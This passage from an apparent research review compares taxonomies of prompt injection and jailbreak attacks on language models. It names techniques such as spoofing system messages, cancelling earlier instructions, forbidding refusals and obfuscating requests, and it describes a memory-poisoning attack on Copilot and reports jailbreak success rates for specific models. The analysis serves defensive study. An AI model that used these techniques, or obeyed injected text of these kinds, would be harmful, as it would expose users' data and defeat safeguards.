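Damianakis and Psounis pair each class of attack with a type of defence. They suggest setting clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted text to counter structural spoofing, decoding text before checking it to counter obfuscation, and screening answers to counter output coercion. Testing defences class by class remains future work. One way to test a pairing is to develop a defence on some attacks in a class and see whether it stops the others, as Sangfor's retrained guardrail did for classical Chinese.

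A taxonomy also has to match defences to combinations of attack properties. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to a supervisor, and an injection adds the attacker as a second recipient. A check on which tools the agent uses finds nothing wrong, because sending an email is the expected action. A check on whether the agent completed the task also passes, because the supervisor receives the report. Chang and colleagues note that attacks of this type, which change only content and preserve the user's task, evade both checks. A table that links each property to one defence could miss that.

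### Building a taxonomy and knowing when to stop

Nickerson and colleagues created their method because designers of taxonomies often worked without one. It has four main stages:

1. Choose a meta-characteristic, the broad property from which all the others must follow. The choice depends on who will use the taxonomy and for what.
2. Set the ending conditions.
3. Start from examples, by finding the characteristics they share and grouping these into dimensions. Alternatively, start from ideas, by proposing dimensions and checking them against examples.
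4. Check the ending conditions. If any of them fails, return to stage 3, possibly from the other direction.

Two sound taxonomies can differ because their meta-characteristics differ. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, while Chang and colleagues classify them roughly by what a defence has to observe or control. Whether the source is trusted, for example, matters greatly for defence but not at all for how the text is constructed.

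The objective ending conditions are that the designers have examined every object or a representative sample, that they added, split or merged nothing in the last round, that every characteristic has at least one example, and that there are no duplicates. The others, which require judgement, are that the taxonomy is concise, robust (detailed enough to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

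Several of these conditions are hard to apply to attacks. Benchmarks and competitions contain such different mixes of techniques that it is unclear what a representative sample would be. A round without changes may only mean that the designers looked at more attacks of the same kinds. The ban on empty characteristics keeps out useless categories, but it could also exclude a possible attack that nobody has tried yet. Kundisch and colleagues allow an empty characteristic if the designers derived it from theory and clearly identify it as empty.

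For attacks, it makes more sense to apply the ending conditions to a dated version than to the taxonomy as a whole. Nickerson and colleagues say that the best taxonomy may change over time. Kundisch and colleagues add points at which designers can resume work after publication without starting over.

Designers often neglect the conditions. Kundisch and colleagues examined 160 articles that built taxonomies, 77% of which used the method of Nickerson and colleagues. Only 48% reported their ending conditions clearly, and only 37% made clear whether their characteristics were exhaustive.

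Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a taxonomy is useful either. Nickerson and colleagues could offer only one sufficient condition, that other people use the taxonomy, and they admitted this was tautological. Kundisch and colleagues recommend testing a finished taxonomy on new objects, with people who did not help to build it. For an attack taxonomy, that could mean asking outside analysts to label incidents disclosed after the taxonomy was published.

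### Where the requirements conflict

Finer labels make agreement harder. In the PIAtlas study, agreement was lower for techniques than for classes. Combining axes can lower agreement even more. If two people agreed on each of nine properties 95% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on the complete configuration only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). Coverage of complete configurations would then depend on much less reliable labels than coverage of single properties.

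Updating categories can disrupt statistics. Suppose analysts record 100 obfuscated attacks in May. In June the editors split the category, and analysts record 60 attacks that use encoding and 50 that use translation. There is no May figure for encoding unless somebody relabels the old attacks. If 15 of the June attacks used both techniques, the total fell to 95, but adding the two June figures gives 110 and suggests an increase. A taxonomy with levels preserves the long-term trend only if analysts count each attack once at the upper level instead of adding up the labels below it.

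Linking categories to defences can also conflict with stability. If two categories are separate because they need different defences, a new defence that works against both can make the distinction redundant, even though the attacks haven't changed.

A more expressive taxonomy is usually harder to use. Nickerson and colleagues accept that conciseness can conflict with robustness. Nine axes already reach the top of the range they suggest, without recording order or dependence. A person reporting an incident may not know whether the system trusted the source or what it kept in memory. Chang and colleagues' labelling software marks such values as lacking information instead of filling in a guess.

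A short public label and a full technical record can serve different users. Software can derive the label from the record, so statistics stay simple while testers keep the details. The full record still takes work to produce, which may be worthwhile only for serious incidents and test sets.

### Can an attack taxonomy be exhaustive?

A yes/no axis is exhaustive, since every attack is, for example, either conditional or not. The nine axes therefore assign every indirect prompt injection to one of 512 configurations. But two attacks with the same configuration may still differ in a way that matters to a defender.

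Nickerson and colleagues distinguish two ways a taxonomy can be comprehensive. It may have a place for every known object, or it may include every dimension of interest. Chang and colleagues don't claim that their taxonomy includes every dimension of interest. They name two more that future systems may need: the medium that carries the attack, such as text or audio, and whether the attack spreads between agents.

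To argue for broad coverage, Damianakis and Psounis suggest that a model in effect makes six decisions before it acts on text, each based on one of the six things that a span can change. The taxonomy's list of classes is therefore complete if the list of decisions is complete. But they describe this as a simplified model of behaviour and treat the six classes as a falsifiable hypothesis.

The main external evidence for the six classes is that none of the 779 categories for constructing attack text in earlier schemes required a seventh. These categories are not independent or random examples, because schemes borrow from each other and describe attacks that people already know. If they were, finding no exceptions would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.4% of such categories fall outside the six classes. Even then, the estimate would not apply to future attacks.

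A default rule makes it hard to notice attacks that don't fit the existing classes. Every injection gives an instruction, so an analyst who follows the rule will label any text that matches no other class as instruction manipulation, even if the attack works in an entirely new way.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by removing the parts of an attack that the labels describe, keeping the rest, and adding the request as a plain command. If the modified attack still succeeds more often than the plain command alone, something unlabeled in the attack is contributing to its success.

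Optimised character strings, such as those GCG produces, are a possible counterexample. Damianakis and Psounis usually classify them as obfuscation because of how they look, although the request beside the string can remain legible. They reply that the strings work through existing mechanisms, and that GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, which is output coercion. Settling the question would require evidence about how the strings affect the model, because their text has no meaning for a labeller to interpret.

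## Can attacks be described as combinations of basic techniques?

A taxonomy can name the basic techniques and describe each attack as a combination of them, so it doesn't need a separate category for each combination. People in software security have described some flaws this way since at least 2008.

### Chains and composites in software security

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of weaknesses that can make software and hardware vulnerable. Most entries describe one weakness, but some describe a combination, either a chain or a composite.

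In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. MITRE's *CWE-680* describes a program that reserves memory for a table of images by multiplying the number of images by the size of each one. If the result is too large to store, it wraps around to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it (a buffer overflow). For example, 429,497 images of 10,000 bytes each need 4,294,970,000 bytes, but a program that stores the total as a 32-bit number would reserve only 2,704 bytes, too little for even one image.

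In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time. The example in MITRE's *CWE-61* involves symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Suppose a program with high privileges writes to a temporary file with a predictable name, in a folder where anyone can create files. An attacker can put a link with that name in the folder first, and the program then overwrites whatever the link points to. An unpredictable name or a private folder would prevent this. (CWE uses "composite" more narrowly than this reference, in which a chain is one kind of composite attack.)

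Some weaknesses make a combination worse without being essential to it. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. A second error, in how the program handles a special character, can let the attacker reach a wider range of files.

These combined entries are mainly useful as explanations. MITRE discourages labelling real vulnerabilities with CWE-680, because labelling each weakness in the chain is more precise. It allows the label CWE-61, but the guidance reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 61* recommends finding and labelling the underlying weaknesses. According to the guidance, attack-oriented composites have not been a focus of research, so CWE is a better precedent for describing flaws than for describing attacks.

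### FAR.AI's building blocks

The research organisation FAR.AI built a similar scheme for jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* lists 67 primitives and gives each one of four roles:

| Role | Number | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work as an attack alone | A document with a gap for the model to fill |
| Augmentation | 21 | Strengthens the attack without carrying the request | A false claim of authority |
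| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content | Encoding text or turning it into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer | A request for more detail |

The scheme also records which part of the model's input each primitive changes: the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the user's main message, the tools or the follow-up. It therefore distinguishes a false claim of authority in the system prompt from the same claim in the user's message.

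To build an attack, a tester takes one core strategy, adds any set of compatible augmentations, applies at most one transformation, and may add a follow-up. The result is a composite, which specifies the primitives and their arrangement. Fixing the remaining details produces a variant, which the tester can run. For example, a composite might present the request as structured data, and its variants might use different data formats.

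If all the primitives were compatible, these rules would allow about 6.1 billion composites (23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7). The 2²¹ comes from including or omitting each of the 21 augmentations, and the 18 and 7 count "no transformation" and "no follow-up" as options. FAR.AI puts the number of valid variants in the hundreds of millions, so incompatibilities probably rule out most of the 6.1 billion.

Allowing only one transformation also avoids most questions about the order in which techniques are applied, because augmentations can appear side by side in the input and the follow-up always comes last.

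### Testing 1,500 variants

FAR.AI could test only a tiny sample of these variants. It drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose another 500. Both sets had to be split evenly among the core strategies, but the red-teamer could choose the other primitives freely.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for specific technical content, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain.

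To save money, the researchers tested the variants in three stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and kept it in a domain only if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 new requests, and tested those that succeeded on at least half of them on all 72. The first stage loses few good attacks, since a variant with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing it.

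The table converts the numbers of universal jailbreaks found in July 2026 into rates:

| Model | Random variants | Expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert pool was half the size. For Grok 4.5, the expert found about six times as many universal jailbreaks, but at a rate 12 times higher. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was about 26 times higher.

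Some combinations could still work despite the zeros. If none of 1,000 random variants succeeds, the true success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that limit, 300,000 of 100 million variants would succeed.

The counts for the other two models are probably too low because the automatic scoring was strict. People who checked 600 responses found that the scoring had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed the same share of every variant's successes, a variant that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology the scoring missed a third of the successes, so even a variant that always worked would average about 67% and usually not count as universal.

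This could help explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology among the random variants. However, both services also blocked most biological requests before the model answered, even without a jailbreak. The older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology among the expert variants, so a positive result was possible under the scoring.

### Counting different jailbreaks

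Many of the 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 share primitives, and describing attacks as combinations of primitives lets us measure this overlap. For its cost estimates, FAR.AI first removes any primitives that every variant contains, then divides the number that two variants share by the number that appear in either. If one variant uses A, B and C and another uses A, B and D, they share two of four primitives, so their overlap is 0.5.

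The researchers then calculate an effective number of different jailbreaks:

N = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢⱼ is the overlap between variants i and j, and wᵢ is a weight based on how likely variant i is to pass the tests. With equal weights, the two variants in the example count as 4 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.33 different jailbreaks. Ten variants would count as one if they were identical and as ten if they had nothing in common.

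A model whose successful jailbreaks are all alike therefore has a higher estimated cost than one with the same number of varied jailbreaks. The estimated average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would actually pay.

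The overlap measure also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides techniques. If A and B were merged into one primitive, the two variants would share one of three primitives and their overlap would fall to 0.33, although the attacks would be unchanged.

### Marginal lift

To find out which primitives help, FAR.AI calculated the marginal lift of each one:

lift = success rate of variants with the primitive − success rate of variants without it

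If variants with a certain persona succeed on 12% of requests and variants without it succeed on 9%, the persona has a lift of 3 percentage points. The researchers calculated lift using only the random variants because the primitives in them vary independently. If an expert always paired the persona with a good core strategy, the persona would look more effective than it is.

The expert's choices matched the measurements well. The five primitives the expert favoured most relative to random search all had positive lift, while five the expert left out had negligible or negative lift. Much of the expert's advantage may therefore have come from leaving out additions that don't help an attack or that weaken it.

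Lift is an average, so it can hide interactions. If a persona adds 10 points to half the core strategies and subtracts 10 from the other half, its lift is zero even though it affects every strategy. Lift also doesn't measure synergy, which requires comparing a combination with separate attempts using its parts. A primitive's lift may not carry over to other targets either. Some primitives helped on both vulnerable models and in all domains, while the effect of others varied.

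### Did the expert find different weaknesses?

FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weak points as random search, only more effectively. It bases this on the two approaches' average success rates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains, which gives ten cases. Where random variants did relatively well, the expert's variants usually did too. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both approaches ranked the ten cases in the same order.

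One explanation is that the safeguards are weaker in some domains, so almost any reasonable attack does better there. The expert also had to use the same 67 primitives and give every core strategy an equal share, which left little room to find a different kind of weakness.

The results across the ten cases could be correlated even if different techniques worked in each pool. Two unrelated techniques that exploit different flaws in the model could both succeed in domains where the output filter is weak and fail where it is strong. Comparing each primitive's lift in both pools would be a better test, though the expert pool would need enough variation to measure it.

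Most universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain, while substantially more of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more.

### Attacks as programs

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for jailbreaks. This approach is more flexible than FAR.AI's scheme, which resembles a form with a fixed number of slots. Each primitive in the language is a function that takes a piece of text and returns another. It can have settings, such as which language to translate into.

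The grammar has essentially two rules:

- A primitive with its settings is a program.
- A program followed by another primitive with its settings is also a program.

A program p with primitives f₁ to fₖ therefore turns a request x into

p(x) = fₖ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

Suppose one primitive puts a request inside an English story, another translates text into French, and both are applied to a request to describe a sunset. Applying the story first produces a story entirely in French, while translating first produces an English story with a French request inside it. These are two different programs, so the language that combines the primitives records their order, which a set of labels would lose.

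The language also separates an attack from the request it carries. The attack success rate of a program is its average success over many requests:

ASR(p) = average over x of H(x, LM(p(x)))

LM is the model under attack. H is 1 if the model's answer is harmful and relevant to the original request, and 0 otherwise.

Because attacks are programs, software can search for new ones. Doumbouya and colleagues gave a language model 15 example programs at a time and had it propose 20 more. They tested each valid proposal on five requests and added those that scored above average to the pool of examples. The search produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%, though that can mean only two successes in five requests. Some attacks had success rates above 90% on models of the time, including Claude 3 Sonnet, but the most effective attacks on one model rarely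 worked as well on the others.

The language includes two very general primitives. One adds any chosen text before or after the request, and the other runs any text-processing code the user supplies. The second can express any transformation, so in principle a taxonomy could consist of that primitive alone. Every attack would then have the same label, which would reveal nothing about how the attack worked.

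When Doumbouya and colleagues rewrote the examples using only the two general primitives, instead of the more specific ones, the attacks found by the search were significantly less successful. Named techniques such as translation and persuasion therefore helped the search as well as human readers, even though they didn't increase what the language could express.

They also claim that the language covers all black-box jailbreaks, which need access only to the model's prompts and answers. The claim holds only for attacks that consist of a single piece of text. FAR.AI's follow-ups come after the model has answered, so one function applied to the original request can't describe the whole exchange.

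### More primitives, easier detection?

PRISM Eval's Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET) has 148 primitives. Of these, 73 change how the prompt frames a request, for instance by placing it in a fictional world, and 75 change the request's wording, for instance by putting it in the past tense.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) used BET to test systems that screen prompts for harmful requests. They built 843 configurations from single primitives, pairs, and random combinations of three or more. Applying these to ten harmful requests and one benign request produced 9,069 prompts.

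The test included 14 general-purpose language models that the researchers asked to judge whether a prompt was harmful, and five detectors built for jailbreaks or prompt injection. The table gives the median for each group:

| Primitives in the prompt | Harmful prompts flagged by general models | Benign prompts flagged by general models | Harmful prompts flagged by dedicated detectors | Benign prompts flagged by dedicated detectors |
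|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85.3% | 2.8% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Two | 88.6% | 5.6% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| Three or more | 88.5% | 23.2% | 78.8% | 76.6% |

Adding primitives made harmful prompts slightly easier for the general models to detect and much easier for the dedicated detectors, but false alarms increased too. With one primitive, the dedicated detectors flagged harmful prompts only 7.2 percentage points more often than benign ones, and with three or more the gap shrank to 2.2 points. These detectors seem to react mainly to the jailbreak technique and much less to the request inside it.

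Whether a benign request in a jailbreak wrapper should trigger an alarm depends on the detector's purpose. Waibl and colleagues count such an alarm as false because they want to detect harmful intent. A company monitoring for people experimenting with jailbreaks might want to flag the request.

BELLS-O measures whether a screening system notices a prompt, not whether a model would comply with it, so the results don't mean that simple attacks are more dangerous. Suppose a simple attack gets past the screen 15% of the time and then succeeds on 10% of those attempts, for an overall success rate of 1.5%. A complicated attack might get past only 11% of the time but then succeed on 40% of those attempts, for an overall rate of 4.4%.

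The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. All the harmful prompts are versions of ten requests, so they provide roughly as much information as 155 independent prompts. All the benign prompts are versions of a single sentence, which makes the false-alarm rates especially uncertain. The test also included only about 400 of the 10,878 pairs that 148 primitives can form.

Which technique an attack uses can matter more than how many it combines. On a separate set of jailbreaks that Waibl and colleagues built, the median system caught 96.0% of harmful requests hidden in structured data but only 11.6% of those drawn as pictures made of text characters, with each technique used alone.

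### Who decides what is basic?

The schemes differ in how many basic techniques they list: FAR.AI has 67, BET 148, and PIAtlas 34. These counts don't show which scheme covers the most attacks, because one scheme may split a technique that another treats as a unit. For example, the BELLS-O researchers' own taxonomy treats several ways of encoding text as one technique, whereas FAR.AI lists different text transformations as separate techniques.

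How a taxonomy divides attacks into strategies can affect test results. FAR.AI spread its random variants evenly over 23 core strategies. Splitting a very effective strategy into two would nearly double its share of the next sample, and the number of universal jailbreaks found would probably rise even if the model stayed the same.

CWE offers one way to decide how fine the divisions should be. It describes weaknesses at several levels, and an entry at the "base" level has enough detail for specific methods of detection and prevention. For attacks, this would mean splitting a primitive when its versions need different defences, so the divisions can change when the defences do. CWE sometimes combines weaknesses from different levels. In its example of a chain, an integer overflow, which is a base entry, is followed by a memory error from a broader level.

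FAR.AI's roles partly solve the problem because they separate techniques by function. A core strategy must be able to carry a request, which a tester can check by running it alone. Testers have no equally simple way to check whether an augmentation is one technique or two.

### Combinations that defeat themselves

A grammar can permit combinations that make no sense as attacks. FAR.AI allows only one transformation because prompts with several tend to be unreadable to the model. It also tells human labellers to reject a success if the technique changed the request so much that the answer no longer serves the original goal. Otherwise, a primitive that simplifies requests could appear effective because it turns them into harmless questions.

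Tests of screening systems need to check that the attack prompts work on a model. A detector may flag a prompt too garbled for any model to follow, and counting that as a caught attack would make the detector look better than it is. BET's random combinations could include such prompts, since Waibl and colleagues didn't test whether the attacks worked on a model.

Rules about which combinations are valid can also go out of date. A taxonomy might exclude two layers of encoding because current models can't decode them, but a later model may be able to. Testers would then miss a possible attack unless they revised the rule. It would be safer to keep such combinations in the taxonomy and mark them as invalid for particular models.

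### Attacks that respond to the target

FAR.AI excludes adaptive attacks, which it calls dynamic. An attack that uses a language model to rewrite a prompt once, without access to the target's answer, still counts as static. A follow-up also counts as static because its text is fixed in advance.

FAR.AI's test uses static attacks because running a new search for every variant and request would be too expensive. But dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how those models would withstand an attacker who adapts, since Nasr and colleagues broke many other defences with adaptive attacks. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard and states that passing it doesn't guarantee security.

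Attacks that combine primitives can also be adaptive. The search in h4rm3l used the target's answers to choose which programs to build on, and the finished attacks were still combinations of named techniques. But a finished program doesn't record how many queries the attacker needed or what feedback the target gave. A defender who wants to limit repeated attempts needs that information as well as the list of primitives.

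## Can an attack be classified along several axes at once?

Security researchers classified computer attacks on several axes long before language models were in common use. Hunt and Hansman (2005) designed a scheme for emergency response teams, which had to categorise a growing number of attacks every day. Simmons, Ellis and Shiva describe the scheme as having four dimensions: the attack vector (how the attack gets in), the target, the vulnerability and the payload (what the attack does). Applegate and Stavrou say that users can add further dimensions.

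Suppose a malicious program arrives by email, exploits a flaw in a mail program and steals passwords. An analyst can give it one value on each dimension. If the program also spreads by itself through a flaw in web servers, it is a blended attack, with two vectors, two targets and two vulnerabilities. The analyst can list both values on each dimension, but the lists don't show which vulnerability goes with which vector. According to Simmons and colleagues, Hunt and Hansman left a better way of classifying blended attacks to future work.

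Two taxonomies of prompt injection from 2026 deal with this problem differently. PIAtlas, by Damianakis and Psounis, has a single axis, how the attacker constructs the text, and lets an attack have several labels on it. Chang and colleagues use nine axes, each a yes/no question, so no attack needs two values on the same axis.

### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis start with a fixed request: an attacker wants an email assistant to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address. They then work out what else in the text the attacker could change to make the assistant comply. They describe the assistant's handling of the text as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text. Each part gives one class:

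| Decision | What the attacker changes | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Its legibility | Obfuscation | Write the request in another language |
| Attribute it to a source | Its apparent source | Structural spoofing | Format the request as a system message |
| Recognise an instruction and rank it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | Cancel the assistant's earlier instructions |
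| Weigh the reasons for complying | The reason to comply | Social engineering | Claim that a deadline is close |
| Judge the request in its situation | The situation | Scenario framing | Describe the exchange as a simulation |
| Choose a form for the answer | The form of the response | Output coercion | Forbid a refusal |

The list of decisions draws on how developers train and prompt models, how models imitate human writing, and which attacks people have documented. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, provides some outside support by giving guidance on five of the six decisions, all but reading the text.

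Each class exploits a different property of models. Structural spoofing works because training teaches models to rely on the format of a conversation. Social engineering works partly because models learn from text written by people, who respond to social pressure. Obfuscation works because the model can read text that a filter can't.

To assign a class, a labeller compares the text with a bare command that makes the same request and checks whether the attacker has changed the part relevant to that class. The labeller decodes any disguised text first, because the other tests need the decoded version. The labeller then tests for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and instruction manipulation, in that order.

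Many techniques seem to fit two classes, so Damianakis and Psounis provide boundary rules. Most of them follow from asking which part of the text the words change:

| Technique | Class | Similar technique | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Scenario framing | Claiming a role for oneself | Social engineering |
| Arguing against a refusal | Social engineering | Forbidding a refusal | Output coercion |
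| Inventing an earlier answer by the assistant | Structural spoofing | Dictating how its next answer begins | Output coercion |
| Marking the instruction as important | Instruction manipulation | Claiming that a real deadline is close | Social engineering |
| Asking the model to translate the request | Instruction manipulation | Writing the request in another language | Obfuscation |
| Using invisible characters that reach the model | Obfuscation | Hiding ordinary text in a web page's comments | None (delivery) |

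In the last row, text in a web page's comments reaches the model in plain form, so PIAtlas treats the hiding as part of delivery and gives it no label. A defender who reads only the PIAtlas labels won't learn that a human reviewer would have missed the text.

### How much do attacks really combine?

Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets, after removing almost as many exact duplicates. They labelled 8,663 templates: 4,663 from benchmarks, which they call the curated set, and 4,000 from the LLMail-Inject competition. A template is an attack text with the specific request replaced by a placeholder, wherever the two could be separated.

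The median curated template has two classes, and 38.3% of templates have only one. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that combining classes is normal, but attackers usually combine only a few.

However, the instruction manipulation class appears in 99.2% of the curated templates, largely because of how the labelling works. Every injection gives an instruction, and the placeholder itself counts as a plain command unless the template embeds, rewords or hides the request. A template that adds a false claim of authority to a plain command therefore has two classes, although the attacker has added only one thing.

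Excluding instruction manipulation, about 24% of the curated templates combine at least two of the other five classes, compared with 61.7% when all six classes count. The 24% includes every template with three or more classes, which make up 23.5% of the set. Templates with exactly two classes qualify only if they lack instruction manipulation, and at most 0.8% do.

One benchmark pulls the figures in the opposite direction. ASB, a benchmark for agents, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by putting 400 tool names into each of five wrappers. Three of the wrappers contain only instruction manipulation, so ASB alone accounts for about 1,200 of the roughly 1,790 templates with a single class. The table shows both effects:

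| Share of templates with | All benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two classes | 62% | 78% | 96% |
| At least two classes besides instruction manipulation | about 24% | about 42% | about 78% |

The near-universal class therefore inflates the count a lot in the benchmarks and much less in the competition. But leaving it out would make the count too low, since the class also includes real techniques, such as cancelling earlier instructions. The share of benchmark templates that meaningfully combine classes probably lies between the values in the two rows.

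Counts of techniques have a similar problem, because they don't show whether the techniques belong to different classes. One ASB wrapper cancels earlier instructions, stresses that the new one is binding and states the request. These three techniques match the median template's count, but they all belong to one class.

The three most common pairs of classes all include instruction manipulation. When those are excluded, the most common are social engineering with scenario framing (482 templates) and structural spoofing with social engineering (428). Even these counts may reflect the habits of a few designers. In BrowseSafe, a benchmark of attacks on AI browsers, 82% of the 1,079 templates contain social engineering and 51% contain scenario framing, so at least 33% contain both. BrowseSafe therefore supplies at least about 350 of the 482 templates that pair the two.

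Individual benchmarks are narrower than the whole collection. AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, which researchers often use to test defences for agents, each contain only two to four of the six classes, and none contains scenario framing. Two collections of injections cover all six classes, but one has only 154 templates and the other has 20.

### What the competition adds

Competition attackers disguised the source of their text and obscured its wording far more often than the benchmark templates did. Labelling errors can't explain the difference in obfuscation. A human check of the labels suggests that the competition's 69% figure is somewhat too high, but the corrected estimates are still 63% for the competition and 5% for the benchmark templates, a gap of 59 percentage points (95% interval 53 to 64).

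It is less clear that the defences caused it. The competition's defences included classifiers that inspect text, which gave attackers a reason to obscure their text. But the competition also targeted a single email assistant, while the benchmarks cover many kinds of system. The sample over-represents attacks that got the assistant to try to send an email, and it pools attempts against different defences. Comparing the same attackers with the defences on and off would be a better test.

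The obfuscation class is also broad. It includes rewording a request, burying it in irrelevant text, and encoding it. A developer who responded to the 69% figure only by adding a decoder could miss many of these attacks.

### Nine yes/no questions

Chang and colleagues choose their properties for a different purpose, which is to help defenders. A property has to pass two tests:

- It captures a distinction that no other property fully expresses.
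- Changing its value makes a real difference to defence. It affects whether an existing defence works, what the defence must observe, where it must act, or what it assumes about the system.

An axis for the attacker's claimed role, such as manager or doctor, would probably fail the second test because the same defences apply to both roles, but an axis for whether the attack tries to change the agent's memory passes, as the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory shows.

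In that attack, the document about Albert Einstein led Copilot to store a malicious instruction, which influenced later answers that contained the user's secrets.

If the document instead contained a request for a single unauthorised action and nothing was stored, only one label would change, from "alters the agent's lasting state" to "does not". An information-flow defence, which tracks where content comes from and limits what untrusted content can influence, covers this one-off version but not the stored instruction. The stored instruction also requires controls on the agent's memory, because it stays in Copilot's memory even after the document is deleted.

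The Copilot attack is also conditional, since it waits for the user's reply. Being conditional and leaving lasting state are separate properties, because each occurs without the other. An attack on a command-line assistant in macOS Terminal acted only when the user asked about a particular customer, but it stored nothing. The benchmark Sleeper Memory contains attacks that plant lasting instructions without any condition.

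Even so, some of the properties affect each other. An attacker can make an attack on-topic by having it act only when the user raises a certain subject. An attack on memory can cause the system to treat untrusted text as trusted. In the Copilot case, the instruction arrives in an untrusted document, but the system may treat it as trusted a week later. A single row of labels can describe the session in which the attack began, but not this later change in trust.

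The nine properties also require more information than PIAtlas does. Only three depend mainly on the attack text: whether it is split, whether it needs decoding and whether it is conditional. Three more require knowing the user's task, and the other three require facts about the system, such as which sources it trusts. PIAtlas can therefore be used to label large collections of attack texts that don't describe the user's task or the system.

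### How reliable are the labels?

For PIAtlas, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and quoted the words behind each one. The first author then labelled 300 of the same templates without seeing its answers. The F1 scores of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques are hard to interpret because one class is nearly universal. Damianakis and Psounis also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

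κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On instruction manipulation, the model and the human agreed on 299 of 300 templates (99.7%). But both assigned the class to nearly every template, so chance would produce about 95.8% agreement. Kappa is (0.997 − 0.958) / (1 − 0.958), or about 0.92. A labeller who assigned the class to every template without reading any would have a kappa of 0. Kappa ranges from 0.90 to 0.97 across the six classes, so the labels carry much more information than guesses based on frequency.

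Complete sets of labels are less reliable. The model and the human chose exactly the same classes for 87.3% of the templates, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. Even two runs of the model on a smaller sample produced identical sets of techniques only 83% of the time. Because a single disputed technique can create a new set, this casts some doubt on the finding that the curated templates contain 631 different sets of labels.

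The model also tended to assign too many labels. It labeled 110 of the 300 templates as obfuscation and 142 as social engineering, while the human labeled 100 and 131. Such errors make attacks look more composite than they are. After correction, the share of curated templates with a single class rises only slightly, from 38.3% to 40.2%. However, the correction treats as the standard the labels of the first author, who helped design the taxonomy.

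Chang and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 1,049 attacks, but many of these reuse the same attack. More than half, 560, come from AgentDojo's office tasks, where they paired each of 14 attacks with each of 40 user tasks. Each pairing is a useful test of whether the attack is on the user's topic. But the task has no effect on whether an attack is conditional, so an attack's 40 pairings provide only one useful test of that label.

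The test also left out whether the system trusts the source, and Chang and colleagues report no comparison between two human labellers. Some of the disagreements they describe depend on conventions:

- A user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the injection requested a different payment that would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. The model labelled the attack on-topic because both actions were payments. The human label was off-topic because the purposes differed.
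- An injection told the agent to cancel an appointment if the answer to a sum was −1, then gave it a sum whose answer is −1. The model labelled the attack conditional. The human label was unconditional because the attacker had already settled the condition.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the second attack would be conditional under a different convention. Another human labeller might well have chosen that convention, so having several people label the same attacks would show where the definitions need more detail.

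### Families of jailbreaks

Jailbreak researchers combined axes before either of these schemes. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao et al., 2024) classifies jailbreaks by both technique and the attacker's intent. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the paper orders techniques by linguistic level and lets the categories overlap, but doesn't cover agents.

*Guarding the Guardrails* builds on that work with seven families of technique: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. Data poisoning here refers to what the attacker puts in the prompt and involves no access to the training data. To refine the families, the researchers gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by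 hand, allowing several techniques per conversation.

The families look similar to the classes of PIAtlas, but the same technique can end up in quite different places:

| Technique | Family in *Guarding the Guardrails* | Class in PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request in capital letters | Privilege escalation | Instruction manipulation |
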